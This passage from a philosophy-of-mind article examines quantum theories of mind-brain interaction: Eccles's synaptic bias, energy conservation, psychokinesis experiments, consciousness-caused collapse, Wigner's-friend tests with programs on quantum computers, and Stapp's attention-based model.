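Eccles proposed an influence on a person's own synapses, not a failure of the Born rule for electrons in a laboratory. Confining the influence to the brain would not necessarily prevent signalling, because only one member of an entangled pair has to be there. If the release of a vesicle were correlated with the state of a distant particle, the person could change the frequencies of the particle's measurement outcomes by forming an intention. *Limits on Quantum Probability Rule by no-Signaling Principle* (2012) analyses an entangled pair in which Alice's measurements obey the Born rule and Bob's follow a different one, and finds that the no-signalling condition still restricts Bob's rule.

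Such correlations are common because decoherence produces them. Cucu points out that a brain in constant contact with its surroundings is entangled with them, so a collapse in the brain must also affect systems outside the body. He adds that the no-signalling theorem prevents anyone from using this to control those systems. Eccles can't use this argument, because the theorem assumes the Born rule, which his proposal abandons.

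In practice, nobody could read a message sent this way. The particles that carry the correlations scatter among countless others, and most are close enough that an ordinary physical influence could have reached them anyway. Stapp's objection shows that Eccles's proposal conflicts with the theory from which Eccles took the idea that single results are not fixed in advance. It does not predict visible anomalies when people raise their arms.

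Another reply is that the bias cancels out. Suppose an intention to move raises the release rate to 35 per cent, an intention to keep still lowers it to 25 per cent, and the two intentions are equally common. The overall rate is then 30 per cent, as the Born rule requires. But the rule applies to every batch of synapses in the same quantum state, and an experimenter who sorted the impulses by intention would find that it failed in both batches. If the bias also cancelled within each batch, the intention would have no effect on how often transmitter is released.

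Leaving the Born rule alone and altering the smooth evolution between measurements doesn't help either. The physicist Steven Weinberg's nonlinear version of quantum mechanics can produce biased probabilities, but Nicolas Gisin showed that it leads to the same kind of causal anomaly. Stapp's objection also applies to his own later proposal of biased answers, which he discusses in *Seeming Backward-in-Time Actions* (2017).

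### Does the mind have to supply energy?

One objection to interactive dualism goes back to Leibniz. Moving matter takes energy, and the total energy does not change, so a mind outside the physical world couldn't move anything without creating energy from nothing. Closer to Truth's *Pitts's Interactionist Dualism, Energy Conservation, and Mental Causation* notes that the problem also arises for property dualists, who think the brain has nonphysical properties with effects of their own.

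Eccles answered that a probability field carries no energy and can act without supplying any. This is reasonable if the possible outcomes have equal energy. A particle keeps the same energy when it tunnels through a barrier, so in the Beck and Eccles model the mind could favour one side of the barrier without adding energy. The cell would provide the energy to open the vesicle.

The answer fails if the alternatives differ in energy. Suppose the quantum state gives a 70 per cent chance of zero energy and a 30 per cent chance of 0.01 electronvolts. The average is 0.003 electronvolts, but a collapse leaves the system with either zero or 0.01. To reconcile this with conservation, Cucu works with the idea that energy is conserved only on average, over many systems prepared in the same way. He thinks that theorems about quantum theory rule out the possibility that the system had one of the two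 energies all along. He also considers whether it exchanged energy with its surroundings, but then there must be a fact about where the energy came from or went.

On that definition, conservation depends on the Born rule. If an intention raises the probability from 30 to 35 per cent, the average energy rises from 0.003 to 0.0035 electronvolts, with no source for the increase. So an intention that shifts the odds between outcomes with different energies violates even the weaker form of conservation.

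Collapse may violate energy conservation even when no mind is involved. In the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, collapses happen spontaneously and confine particles to small regions. Because of the uncertainty principle, this widens the spread of their velocities and raises their energy on average. Physicists take the theory seriously as long as it doesn't predict more heating than anyone has observed. Cucu takes this as a precedent for dualists, who could also say that conservation sometimes fails.

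Some dualists have hoped that the uncertainty principle would hide any missing energy. David Wilson calculated in 1999 that even breaking one hydrogen bond, a weak link between molecules, could escape detection for only 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. The movements of ions that matter to a neuron take about a thousandth of a second, hundreds of billions of times longer. As Cucu points out, energy conservation would still be violated even if the violation were too small to detect.

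Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, advise dualists to examine where the conservation law comes from instead of trying to satisfy it. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved that energy is conserved if the laws of physics stay the same over time, and the converse also holds. For example, energy is conserved when a ball is lifted and falls back because the strength of gravity doesn't change in between. Lifting a one-kilogram ball by one metre takes about 9.8 joules. If gravity then became 10 per cent stronger, the ball would release about 10.8 joules on its way down, and anyone could gain energy by repeating the cycle.

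If a mind acts on a synapse at one moment and not at another, what governs the synapse differs between those moments, so Noether's theorem gives no reason to expect energy to be conserved there. Insisting on conservation assumes that no mind is acting, which is what the objection was supposed to prove. *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* (2019) stresses that conservation is local, meaning that the energy in any volume changes only by what flows across its boundary. A failure of conservation in one synapse is therefore compatible with conservation everywhere else.

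This answers the argument from principle, but not the evidence. Physicists have found the same laws in every material they have tested, and a brain consists of the same kinds of atoms. A dualist who accepts exceptions in brains still has to explain when they occur and how large they are. Cucu himself thinks the real difficulty is explaining how laws of nature could allow such exceptions. The difficulty is greater for the Born rule than for energy conservation.

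### Experiments with random devices

If intentions can change quantum odds, the effect might also appear outside the body, where it is much easier to measure. Psi Encyclopedia's *Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research (PEAR) Laboratory* describes the best-known attempt to find it, which started in 1979 under the engineer Robert Jahn and ran until 2007. Volunteers sat beside an electronic generator that produced random ones and zeros, probably by quantum tunnelling. Each trial added up 200 of these bits, so the expected score was 100. Before each run, the computer recorded whether the volunteer would try for high scores, try for low scores or leave the machine alone.

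*Mind/Machine Interaction Consortium* (Jahn, Dunne and colleagues, 2000) summarises 12 years of this work. Across 522 series by 91 people, scores moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.0208 per trial. That is about one extra bit in 10,000, but the number of trials was so large that the result was 3.8 standard deviations from chance.

Laboratories in Freiburg, Giessen and Princeton then tried to repeat the result with identical equipment. Each ran 250 sessions of 3,000 trials, with 227 volunteers in all. The shift was 0.0034 per trial, or 0.6 standard deviations. Jahn and colleagues accepted that their main hypothesis had failed but reported unusual patterns in the details, such as differences between subgroups. They had examined so many details that some would look unusual by chance.

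The replication used thermal noise in resistors, so a defender could say that it lacked the necessary quantum event. But the three laboratories chose this device partly because the earlier effects did not seem to depend on the physical source of the randomness.

In *Examining psychokinesis*, Bösch, Steinkamp and Boller (2006) combined 380 studies of whether intention can influence random number generators. They found a significant but very small overall effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as would be expected if small studies that found little or no effect often went unpublished. Defenders replied that the size of a real effect might depend on the size of the study. *On blowing trumpets to the tulips* (2006), a comment on the analysis, argues that it is nearly impossible to draw any conclusion from these studies.

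*Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness* (Maier, Dechamps and Pflitsch, 2018) reports a later experiment using a source that was certainly quantum. A generator sent single photons towards a partly reflecting surface, so that each took one of two paths with equal probability. The path decided whether a volunteer saw a pleasant or an unpleasant picture. After a short relaxation exercise meant to make them optimistic, 12,571 people each saw 100 pictures, and 50.02 per cent of all the pictures were pleasant. The researchers had decided to stop once the data favoured either an effect or no effect by a factor of ten, and the data reached that threshold for no effect.

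Converting these results to percentage points makes them easier to compare. The last column gives the typical variation that chance alone would produce.

| Experiment | Shift from 50 per cent | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Princeton work | 0.0104 | 0.0027 |
| Three-laboratory replication | 0.0017 | 0.0029 |
| Maier and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.045 |

The photon experiment was too small to detect a shift as slight as the one reported from Princeton, so the three-laboratory study remains the better test of that claim. All three experiments would easily have detected a shift of five percentage points, the amount used in the example of Eccles's proposal.

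Maier and colleagues also describe two earlier studies in which smokers watched a quantum generator select pictures, some of them of cigarettes. The first found strong evidence of an effect, and a preregistered replication found strong evidence against one. Some researchers explain such failures by the no-signalling condition, suggesting that an effect must fade when people try to repeat it because a dependable one would allow signals. Maier and colleagues concede that nobody could distinguish an effect that fades in this way from one that never existed. Eccles could not use this explanation, because people move their arms dependably all their lives.

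After seeing their data, Maier and colleagues noticed that the running total rose and fell faster than in a simulation without volunteers, and suggested that this might be a sign of the fading effect. In a commentary on the study, Grote (2018) calculated that chance alone would produce such a difference about 33 per cent of the time.

The parapsychologist Dean Radin has tested a different kind of influence. When light passes through two narrow slits, it forms an interference pattern, which weakens if anything records which slit the light went through. In *Consciousness and the Double-Slit Interference Pattern*, Radin, Michel and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to alternate between directing their attention towards the apparatus and away from it, over 40 periods. They predicted that attention would weaken the pattern, as a measurement would. This is closer to Stapp's idea that minds make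 measurements than to Eccles's idea that they bias the results. Radin's group later reported effects of about 0.001 per cent in the brightness of the light.

In *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*, Walleczek and von Stillfried (2019) describe a stricter test that they commissioned from Radin himself. He ran 250 sessions with volunteers and 250 with nobody present, 10,000 trials in all, under an analysis fixed in advance. The sessions with volunteers did not show the predicted effect. One comparison from the empty room did, with a 2.1 per cent probability of arising by chance. That false effect was at least ten times as large as the one Radin had claimed for attention.

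Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020) replied in a commentary that the study made eight comparisons, so it had a 34 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 per cent threshold. This weakens the case that the apparatus was faulty, but it doesn't change the study's failure to find an effect of attention. They also reported a difference in the variability of the data that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

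Radin has since run a preregistered study of his own, *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (2025), in which he sent optical devices to 47 people chosen for their experience in focusing attention. The combined data did not support any of his three hypotheses. In an exploratory analysis, he found that interference declined steadily while people were observing it and not otherwise. A pattern found this way needs to be predicted beforehand and tested in a new experiment.

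### From devices to synapses

These results don't refute Eccles, because he held that a mind acts on synapses in its own brain that impulses are already reaching, and the experiments used a generator outside the brain. A dualist can consistently hold that intentions change quantum odds only in the cortex. But the experiments leave that claim without independent support, and it would need a special law for brains that no other observation suggests.

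Even the original Princeton result would have done little to help Eccles. If an intention raised release probabilities by only 0.01 percentage points, 1,000 active synapses would produce about one-tenth of an extra release, while the total typically varies by about 14 through chance alone. For the effect to be more than three times the usual chance variation, the mind would have to shift about 175 million active synapses in the same direction.

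The effect Eccles needed at each synapse is much larger and should be easier to detect. An experimenter who recorded 3,000 impulses at one terminal with the intention and 3,000 without it, all else equal, could distinguish 35 per cent from 30 per cent at about four standard deviations.

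## Does quantum measurement need a conscious observer?

Stapp avoids Eccles's conflict with the Born rule by leaving the probabilities of outcomes unchanged. But his account requires conscious acts to be quantum measurements, whereas most physicists think a Geiger counter can make a measurement with nobody in the room. The argument for giving consciousness a role starts from a problem that von Neumann described in 1932.

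### The movable boundary

A measuring instrument consists of atoms, so quantum theory should apply to it as well. De Barros and Oas (2016), in *Can we Falsify the Consciousness-Causes-Collapse Hypothesis in Quantum Mechanics?*, work through the consequences. Suppose an instrument has a pointer that moves to "up" when it meets an electron pointing up, and to "down" when it meets one pointing down. The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that a superposition going in produces the matching superposition coming out. An electron in the state a (up) + b (down) therefore leaves the pair in the state

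a (up, pointer at "up") + b (down, pointer at "down")

A camera aimed at the pointer would join the superposition, and so would an eye, an optic nerve and a brain. Nothing in the equation ends this chain, yet people always see the pointer in one place. Von Neumann concluded that anyone who uses the theory has to draw a boundary between the observed system and the observer, and apply collapse there.

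He also showed that the position of the boundary doesn't affect the predicted results. If the electron collapses first, it becomes "up" with probability |a|², and the pointer and the brain follow. If nothing collapses until the brain is involved, the whole chain collapses together, and the probability that somebody sees "up" is again |a|².

This allows collapse to occur at a conscious observer at the end of the chain, but equally in the instrument. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, read von Neumann as neutral between the two. They add that the boundary is not completely arbitrary, because its position affects the predictions for a measurement on the electron and the pointer together. Suppose a and b are equal, and an experimenter tests whether the pair is in the superposition written above. The result is always "yes" if nothing has collapsed,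 but "yes" only half the time if the pair has collapsed to either alternative. This measurement is extraordinarily difficult for anything as large as a pointer.

### Wigner's friend

In 1939 the physicists Fritz London and Edmond Bauer wrote of "the essential role played by the consciousness of the observer". According to de Barros and Oas, London and Bauer reasoned that we can be sure there is no superposition only when somebody becomes aware of the result, since nobody is ever aware of a superposition. But if a brain did enter a superposition of seeing "up" and seeing "down", each alternative would contain a person who had seen one definite result and would say so. People would therefore report definite results whether or not their awareness had collapsed the superposition.

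Eugene Wigner went further in 1961 and argued that the Schrödinger equation fails for conscious beings. He imagined waiting outside a closed laboratory while a friend inside measures a particle and sees a result. If Wigner applies the equation to the whole laboratory, he has to describe the friend as being in a superposition of having seen each result. But when he asks, the friend will say that the result was already clear before the question. Wigner found it absurd that his friend had been in "a state of suspended animation" until then, although he would have accepted the same description of an atom. If he was right, consciousness changes the physical state of the laboratory, whereas von Neumann's boundary could be a matter of convenience.

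Wigner gave up this view in the late 1970s, after reading the German physicist Dieter Zeh. In 1970, in one of the first papers on what became known as decoherence, Zeh had argued that large bodies are never isolated from their surroundings. A room with a person in it exchanges light and heat with the outside, so nobody could show interference between the two versions of the friend, and the equation for an isolated system doesn't apply. Since decoherence does not pick a result, Wigner still could not explain why the friend sees only one. He came to think that the equations need changing for large bodies, conscious or not.

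### Physics without observers

Okón and Sebastián, in *How to (Back Up or) Refute (certain) Quantum Theories of Consciousness*, present the problem as three statements that can't all be true: the quantum state describes a system completely, it always changes according to the Schrödinger equation, and measurements have definite results.

David Bohm's theory drops the claim that the quantum state is a complete description. Particles also have definite positions at all times, and the quantum state guides their motion, so the pointer always has a definite position too. Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation drops the claim that a measurement has a single definite result. The friend divides into one who sees "up" and one who sees "down", much as Marchal's traveller ends up in two cities.

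Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber changed the Schrödinger equation instead. In their theory, each particle collapses at random about once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. A pointer has about 10²³ particles, and the collapse of any one fixes the position of the whole pointer. A superposition of two pointer positions therefore lasts about a ten-millionth of a second.

QBism, which Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack helped to develop, makes an agent central to quantum theory but gives that agent no special power over matter. A quantum state expresses what one agent expects to experience after acting on the world, and the agent can use the Born rule to keep those expectations consistent. Collapse is the agent's revision of those expectations after learning a result. Wigner and his friend can assign different states because they have had different experiences.

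Physics therefore does not require collapse by consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen accept this, but reply that if having rivals were a reason to reject an interpretation, we would have to reject them all. They also argue that the usual objections are circular. Many physicists reject collapse by consciousness because it leads to dualism, while many philosophers reject dualism because they think physics leaves no role for a nonphysical mind. Neither objection has much force against someone who accepts both dualism and collapse by consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen, who have considerable sympathy for many-worlds, think the real difficulty is stating an exact law for the collapse.

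### Consciousness that resists superposition

The simplest law they consider says that consciousness can never be in a superposition. The electron, the instrument, the eye and the early visual system all enter a superposition, but when the superposition is about to reach the part of the brain that underlies experience, the entire chain collapses with Born-rule probabilities. Under this law, the collapse always leads to a definite state of consciousness, so nobody has to choose a question. In Stapp's theory, the agent's question determines what collapses, and he has to take the choice of question as basic.

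This law would prevent conscious states from ever changing. Quantum states change continuously, so a brain can get from one conscious state to another only through superpositions of the two, which at first consist almost entirely of the old state. Forbidding these superpositions has the same effect as measuring the brain constantly, and each measurement would return it to the old state. This is an extreme case of the quantum Zeno effect, on which Stapp relies. Nobody could wake up from a nap, and a universe that began without consciousness would never acquire any.

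Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of consciousness but make them unstable. To measure how much two conscious states differ, they use Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. In this theory, a number called Φ measures how far a system's causal powers exceed those of its parts taken separately. For example, Φ is 1 for two units that swap states at every step and 0 for two unconnected units.

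Φ alone is not enough to trigger collapse. If someone watches a screen that is in a superposition of green and blue, the two experiences may well have the same Φ, and then nothing would collapse. Okón and Sebastián, who use Φ in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), answer that decoherence makes such an exact match very unlikely. Chalmers and McQueen instead use the Q-shape, which in Tononi's theory is a mathematical description of the whole structure of an experience and would differ between green and blue.

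For the collapse itself they adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared the process to gambling. Two players start with 60 and 40 dollars and toss a coin for a dollar at a time until one of them has everything. The first player wins 60 per cent of the time. In the same way, |a|² and |b|² fluctuate until one of them reaches 1, and each wins as often as the Born rule requires. For collapse onto definite values of a quantity A, the change in the state over a short time dt is

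dψ = [−(i/ħ)H dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

The first term, which contains the energy operator H, is the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. In the other two, ⟨A⟩ is the average value of A in the current state, dW is a small random number corresponding to the coin toss, and λ sets the speed of collapse. If A already has a definite value, A − ⟨A⟩ is zero and only the ordinary evolution remains. The further apart the alternative values of A are, the faster the state collapses to one of them.

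Chalmers and McQueen replace A with a set of operators for Q-shape. A network of n two-state units needs 2²ⁿ⁺¹(2ⁿ − 1) operators, which is 96 for two units and about 2.1 billion for ten. The law is mathematically exact, but the number of operators grows so quickly that nobody could calculate what it implies for a brain.

The repair also removes Wigner's reason for bringing in consciousness. He thought superpositions of experiences were absurd, but people would now often be in slight or brief ones. Chalmers and McQueen admit that they can't say what such a state would be like, and they consider this a significant drawback. It would not resemble double vision, which people can notice and report.

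Chalmers and McQueen's model also gives intentions little control. Collapse still follows the Born rule, so consciousness makes one of the available actions happen without making the sensible one more likely. People would behave the same way if an unconscious property of the brain caused the collapses. Chalmers and McQueen accept most of this objection and say only that consciousness would still be the actual cause. Stapp wants intentions to have more control, which is why he needs the agent's choice of questions.

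Chalmers and McQueen's model makes predictions. If even two connected units have a Q-shape, researchers could use a quantum computer to put them into a superposition of two Q-shapes and look for interference. Finding it would refute the version of the theory in which collapse is fast. A quantum logic gate built in 2016 came close to providing this test, but its units seem to lack the two-way feedback that a nonzero Φ normally requires. Chalmers and McQueen expect experiments to find such superpositions, and suggest that a defender could then say that consciousness begins only above some threshold of Φ. Physicists have already observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, which is hard to reconcile with fast collapse if very simple systems are conscious.

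### Could a second observer tell that someone has looked?

Okón and Sebastián point out that a timestamped record cannot show whether an instrument caused collapse without a conscious observer. An instrument sealed in a box with an electron could record its result and the time at noon, and somebody could open the box an hour later and find "up, 12:00". But they would also find a record stamped 12:00 if collapse happened only when they opened the box, because both alternatives in the superposition contained one.

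*Wave-packet reduction as a medium of communication* (1977), by Hall, Kim, McElroy and Shimony, reports an experiment in which two counters registered decays from the same radioactive source. One observer either looked at the first counter or didn't. A second observer watched the other counter after a short delay and tried to tell whether the first observer had looked. The second observer was right half the time, the rate expected by chance. Hall and his colleagues took this to cast doubt on the hypothesis that an observer's mind causes collapse.

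That conclusion holds only if a person can feel whether a counter has collapsed. Quantum theory gives no reason to expect this. Under the no-signalling condition, the first observer's looking doesn't change the probabilities of anything the second might see, feel or say. Someone who believes that consciousness causes collapse and accepts the Born rule would therefore have predicted the result that Hall and his colleagues obtained.

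In *Does Consciousness Collapse the Wave Function* (2003), the psychologist Dick Bierman objects instead that the delay between the counters was only a few microseconds, far too short for the first observer to become conscious of anything. He lengthened it to one second and recorded the second observer's brain waves to catch the brain's response before awareness. In about half the trials, the first observer saw a flash when a particle was detected. In every trial, the second observer heard a beep one second after the detection.

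Bierman compared ten peaks in recordings from 30 students and found that three differed between the two conditions. He put the probability of this happening by chance at about 1 per cent. But his calculation treated the peaks as independent, even though they came from the same recordings and two of the three that differed were only 24 milliseconds apart. He thought the evidence was too weak for so large a claim. A later replication, reported in *Consciousness and Quantum Physics*, added a non-quantum event as a control and found no such difference in either condition.

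Other critics have argued that existing data settle the matter. Yu and Nikolić (2010), in *Quantum mechanics needs no consciousness (and the other way around)*, relied on an experiment with pairs of photons, in which one photon could reveal which of two slits its partner had come from. They reasoned that if only consciousness causes collapse, an interference pattern should appear as long as nobody is aware of that information. De Barros and Oas reply that no pattern would appear in that arrangement anyway. The pattern appears only when experimenters erase the information about the slits and then sort the detections of one photon by those of its partner.

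A sound test must look for interference in the instrument and the particle together. Okón and Sebastián propose doing this with no conscious being in the box. If the interference is gone, the instrument was enough to cause the collapse. If it survives with many kinds of instrument, consciousness becomes a more plausible cause. De Barros and Oas think a test must include a conscious being, and that such a being must be warm. Restoring its original state would mean controlling every particle it had exchanged heat with, so they regard the hypothesis that consciousness causes collapse as impossible to refute in practice.

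### A program as the friend

A quantum computer avoids the problem of heat because it can run a computation backwards and restore its starting state. Recent versions of Wigner's thought experiment use this reversal. In the simplest version, Alice and Bob share entangled pairs of particles, and a friend called Charlie measures Alice's particle inside a laboratory. Alice then either asks Charlie for the result and takes it as her own, or reverses everything that happened in the laboratory, including Charlie's memory, and measures the particle herself along another direction. Bob chooses one of two directions along which to measure his particle.

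Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, state the theorem with two assumptions. The first is that Charlie's result is a single fact for everybody, even when Alice goes on to erase it. The second is that a free choice is correlated only with events that a light signal from it could reach. Write each result as +1 or −1, and let E(x, y) be the average product of Alice's and Bob's results when Alice makes choice x and Bob makes choice y. The assumptions then imply

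−E(1,1) + E(1,2) − E(2,1) − E(2,2) ≤ 2

With well-chosen directions, quantum theory without collapse predicts that each of the four terms contributes about 0.71, for a total of 2.83. On Wigner's 1961 view, however, Charlie's observation collapses the pair and Alice can't undo it, so both terms for her second choice fall to zero and the total is 1.41.

The inequality has the same form as one from the physicist John Bell's theorem, which needs a further assumption, such as that every result is fixed in advance. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) notes that when Alice and Bob each have three choices, the friend's version rules out fewer correlations than Bell's. Breaking its limits is therefore a stronger result. If the friend is an observer, anyone who accepts a total above 2 has to give up one of the two assumptions. Everett and the QBists give up the assumption of a single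 fact, and Bohm's theory allows faster-than-light influences.

Experimenters have already broken the limit using a photon's path as the friend, but few people would call that an observer. In 2023 Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel proposed instead using a program with human-level intelligence, running on a quantum computer. Their argument requires that the thoughts such a program reports are as real as a person's. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* calls it debatable whether the program would be a genuine observer. Existing quantum computers are also far too small to run such a program.

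As a first step, Laux and Cavalcanti ran four very simple programs on an IBM quantum computer. One records a result and sets a switch accordingly. The most elaborate records a result, uses it to set the size of a bet on a second measurement, and then collects any winnings. After the first result, the chance of winning is either ¼ or ¾, and the program raises its stake when the chance is ¾. The experimenters worked out this rule beforehand, and the program's memory holds two quantum bits.

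The total was 2.47 for the switch and 2.31 for the betting program, with the other two in between, so all four exceeded the limit of 2. The test can't exclude ordinary signals between Alice and Bob, because they were parts of one chip and would have to be about 1.8 kilometres apart. Laux and Cavalcanti attribute the betting program's lower total to noise, because the program needs more operations. They add that their data can't exclude a further effect of the program's complexity. A theory of conscious collapse would predict that kind of effect for a sufficiently advanced program.

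If a human-level program produced a total near 2.83, a computationalist who considered it conscious would have to conclude that conscious observation doesn't cause collapse. Stapp could still deny that the program was conscious.

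## How does Stapp say attention steers the brain?

Stapp accepts the idea, from von Neumann and Wigner, that conscious observation collapses the quantum state, and he locates the collapse in the observer's own brain. When a woman sees a pointer swing to the right, the state of her brain collapses to the part consistent with having seen it. But if physical law fixed a single course for her brain, her mind could not affect what she did next. Stapp therefore has to claim that physical law leaves a brain with many possible courses of action and that attention can hold it to one of them.

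### The calcium ion

His main argument for the many possible courses concerns calcium. Stapp (2000) grants in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* that a classical model might cover everything in the brain except the movement of calcium ions from their channels to the sites where they trigger vesicle release. He estimates in *On Quantum Theories of the Mind* that the quantum spread in an ion's velocity is about 1.5 metres per second as it leaves a channel 1 nanometre wide, roughly twice the minimum that the uncertainty principle allows.

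The ion's thermal speed is about 300 times greater. If the ion flies straight to a trigger site 50 nanometres away, its position on arrival is uncertain by about 50/300, or 0.17 nanometres. A calcium ion is about 0.2 nanometres across, and Stapp takes the trigger site to be about the same size, so this uncertainty could determine whether the ion hits the site.

Other statements of the argument use a much larger spread. Later in *On Quantum Theories of the Mind*, Stapp calls the spread "large compared to the ion size", which is not true of 0.2 nanometres. According to *The Parallel Principle*, Stapp's view is that the ion grows to many times its classical size on its way to the vesicles. *Electroencephalographic field influence on calcium momentum waves* (2011) cites his 1993 book, *Mind, Matter, and Quantum Mechanics*, for the assumption that the spread can be as wide as a synapse, about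 a micrometre.

The difference comes from how long the ion's quantum state spreads without interruption. At its thermal speed, an ion would cover 50 nanometres in about a tenth of a nanosecond. But an ion in water collides with molecules all the time and has to diffuse, which takes about a microsecond over that distance. A state that widened at 1.5 metres per second for a whole microsecond would reach 1,500 nanometres, more than the width of a typical nerve terminal. *A primer on quantum mechanics and its interpretations* (2010) allows even longer. It starts with a spread of 10 nanometres, takes a tenth of a millisecond as the time, and arrives at 500 nanometres. (The usual formula for a free particle gives about 8,000.)

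None of these calculations describes an ion in water. The one that assumes a straight flight ignores collisions with water molecules. Those that use longer travel times depend on the collisions for those times, but let the ion's quantum state spread as if it were in empty space. In a real nerve terminal, heat scatters the ions over tens of nanometres, so it is the larger source of randomness here, as it was for Eccles's vesicle. Stapp's figures show that a classical description of the ion is wrong in principle, but not that the ion's own quantum uncertainty determines in many cases whether transmitter is released.

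Stapp has a partial answer, because he doesn't depend on calcium alone. Schwartz and colleagues present calcium as a case in which physiologists know the relevant sizes, but they need only some large quantum effect somewhere in the brain. Stapp also treats the entire universe as one quantum system, so for him the jostling of the water is part of the same spreading quantum state. Any release that heat leaves uncertain is then open in the quantum state too, and the width of a single ion's state matters much less. A physicist who thinks that collapses happen constantly without observers, as Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed, will not accept this.

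### From synapses to actions

If one vesicle can open or stay shut, N vesicles have 2ᴺ combinations. Ten vesicles have 1,024, and a thousand have about 10³⁰¹. Stapp holds that all of these combinations are present in the brain's quantum state, with comparable weight, until a collapse occurs. That is true only if each vesicle has close to an even chance of opening. If each of ten vesicles has a 30 per cent chance, all ten staying shut is nearly 5,000 times as likely as all ten opening. Each vesicle can also open slightly earlier or later, which adds more alternatives.

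Most of these combinations would lead to the same behaviour. If 1,000 synapses each release transmitter 30 per cent of the time, nearly all the likely combinations have between 260 and 340 releases, and the next neuron may respond to all of them in much the same way. Stapp answers that the brain is a nonlinear system with plenty of stored chemical energy, so small uncertainties can grow into large ones. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a shadowy form and is so close to both fight and flight that a little noise could determine the response. This is plausible for finely balanced choices, but a brain with a strong reason to flee will produce flight under almost every combination.

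### Questions put to the brain

Stapp links each possible experience E to its own "yes" operator, P(E). This is a projection operator, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once (P² = P). Stapp (1999), in *Attention, Intention, and Will in Quantum Physics*, gives the example of a particle in a box. P sets the probability of finding the particle to zero throughout the right half of the box and leaves the left half unchanged. Applying P again changes nothing further. P then represents the answer "yes" to the question "Is the particle in the left half?"

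In the brain, P(E) removes every pattern of activity that is incompatible with E. If E is the experience of noticing that a door is open, P(E) keeps the patterns that tend to record this in memory. If E is an intention to raise an arm, P(E) keeps the patterns that tend to make the arm rise. *From quantum nonlocality to mind-brain interaction* describes vesicle releases as splitting the brain's state into branches, some of which a conscious event discards.

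Stapp's P(E) acts on a large part of the brain at once, whereas Eccles had the mind act at individual synapses. Schwartz and colleagues attribute this difference to the uncertainty principle, under which confining the action to a point would add so much energy that the brain would explode.

Let S be the state of the part of the brain in question. As with the electron, Process 1 replaces S with PSP + (I − P)S(I − P). Schwartz and colleagues show what this removes by writing S as a sum of four parts:

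S = PSP + (I − P)S(I − P) + PS(I − P) + (I − P)SP

The last two parts describe interference between "yes" and "no", and Process 1 removes them. If they are already zero, Process 1 changes nothing. In Stapp's account, nature then chooses the answer, with probabilities given by the Born rule. The brain is left in the state PSP after a "yes" and (I − P)S(I − P) after a "no".

In *Chance, Choice, and Consciousness*, an early version of his theory, Stapp did not try to show that the brain processes that conscious thoughts control follow the quantum statistics given by the Born rule. By 2000 he had made the rule a fixed part of the theory, and he kept it until 2015, when he proposed biased answers.

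### Templates for action

Stapp uses "template for action" to mean a pattern of brain activity that tends to cause a particular action if it lasts long enough. When a person intends to do something and nature answers "yes", the collapse puts the corresponding template in place. In *Philosophy of Mind and the Problem of Free Will*, Stapp (2008) supposes that people learn by trial and error which feeling of intention goes with which template. For example, an infant trying to reach a rattle learns which efforts bring the hand closer.

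He adds that this learning is possible only if efforts already have physical effects. If they had none, an intention could stop matching its accompanying action without harming the infant, and nothing would correct the mismatch. Stapp's theory can therefore accommodate the good fit between intentions and actions. The fit isn't independent evidence that efforts have effects, because an identity theorist would say that the infant's brain learns the same connections in the ordinary way.

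The 1999 version describes the template in more detail. Stapp assumes that an alert brain contains a running representation of the body and its surroundings, which he calls the body-world schema. An intention includes an image of the body as it will be a moment later, and the matching schema in the brain tends to bring the movement about. Each intention also supplies a question for a later experience, namely whether what happened is what the person intended.

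In the 2000 paper, the first question in such a sequence comes from the brain. The Schrödinger equation generates a mass of possibilities. The candidate at each moment is the experience E whose operator P(E) has the greatest weight in the brain's state S, meaning the largest trace of SP(E). The person only chooses whether to consent to putting that question to nature.

This rule is incomplete because Stapp's 2000 paper sets no limit on how vague the experience can be. A vague experience always has at least as much weight as a specific one that falls under it, just as a particle is at least as likely to be in the left half of a box as in the top left corner. The intention to move an arm would therefore always take precedence over the intention to raise the left arm, and the intention to do something would take precedence over both.

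Later papers reduce the mind's role further. In Schwartz and colleagues' version, mental effort controls only the "attention density", the rate at which Process 1 events occur. Passive events involve little feeling of effort and can occur singly, while active ones come in rapid sequences. In 2008 Stapp called the timing of the events "the only influence granted to mind by this model", with physical conditions fixing all their other features. Stapp relies on the quantum Zeno effect to argue that the mind still has enough control, even though it selects neither the question nor the answer.

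### How repeated questions hold a state in place

The physicists Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan named the effect in 1977 after Zeno of Elea, the Greek philosopher who argued that a flying arrow is at rest at every instant. The derivation needs only the Schrödinger equation and the Born rule. Suppose a system starts in a state ψ for which the answer to some question is certainly "yes". After a short time t its state is

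ψ(t) = (1 − iHt/ħ − H²t²/2ħ² + …) ψ

where H is the energy operator. The amplitude for finding the system still in ψ is the overlap between ψ and ψ(t). Writing ⟨H⟩ and ⟨H²⟩ for averages in the state ψ, it is

1 − i⟨H⟩t/ħ − ⟨H²⟩t²/2ħ²

The Born rule takes the squared absolute value. The term proportional to t is imaginary, so it contributes only at order t², and the probability of "yes" is

p(t) ≈ 1 − (ΔE)²t²/ħ²

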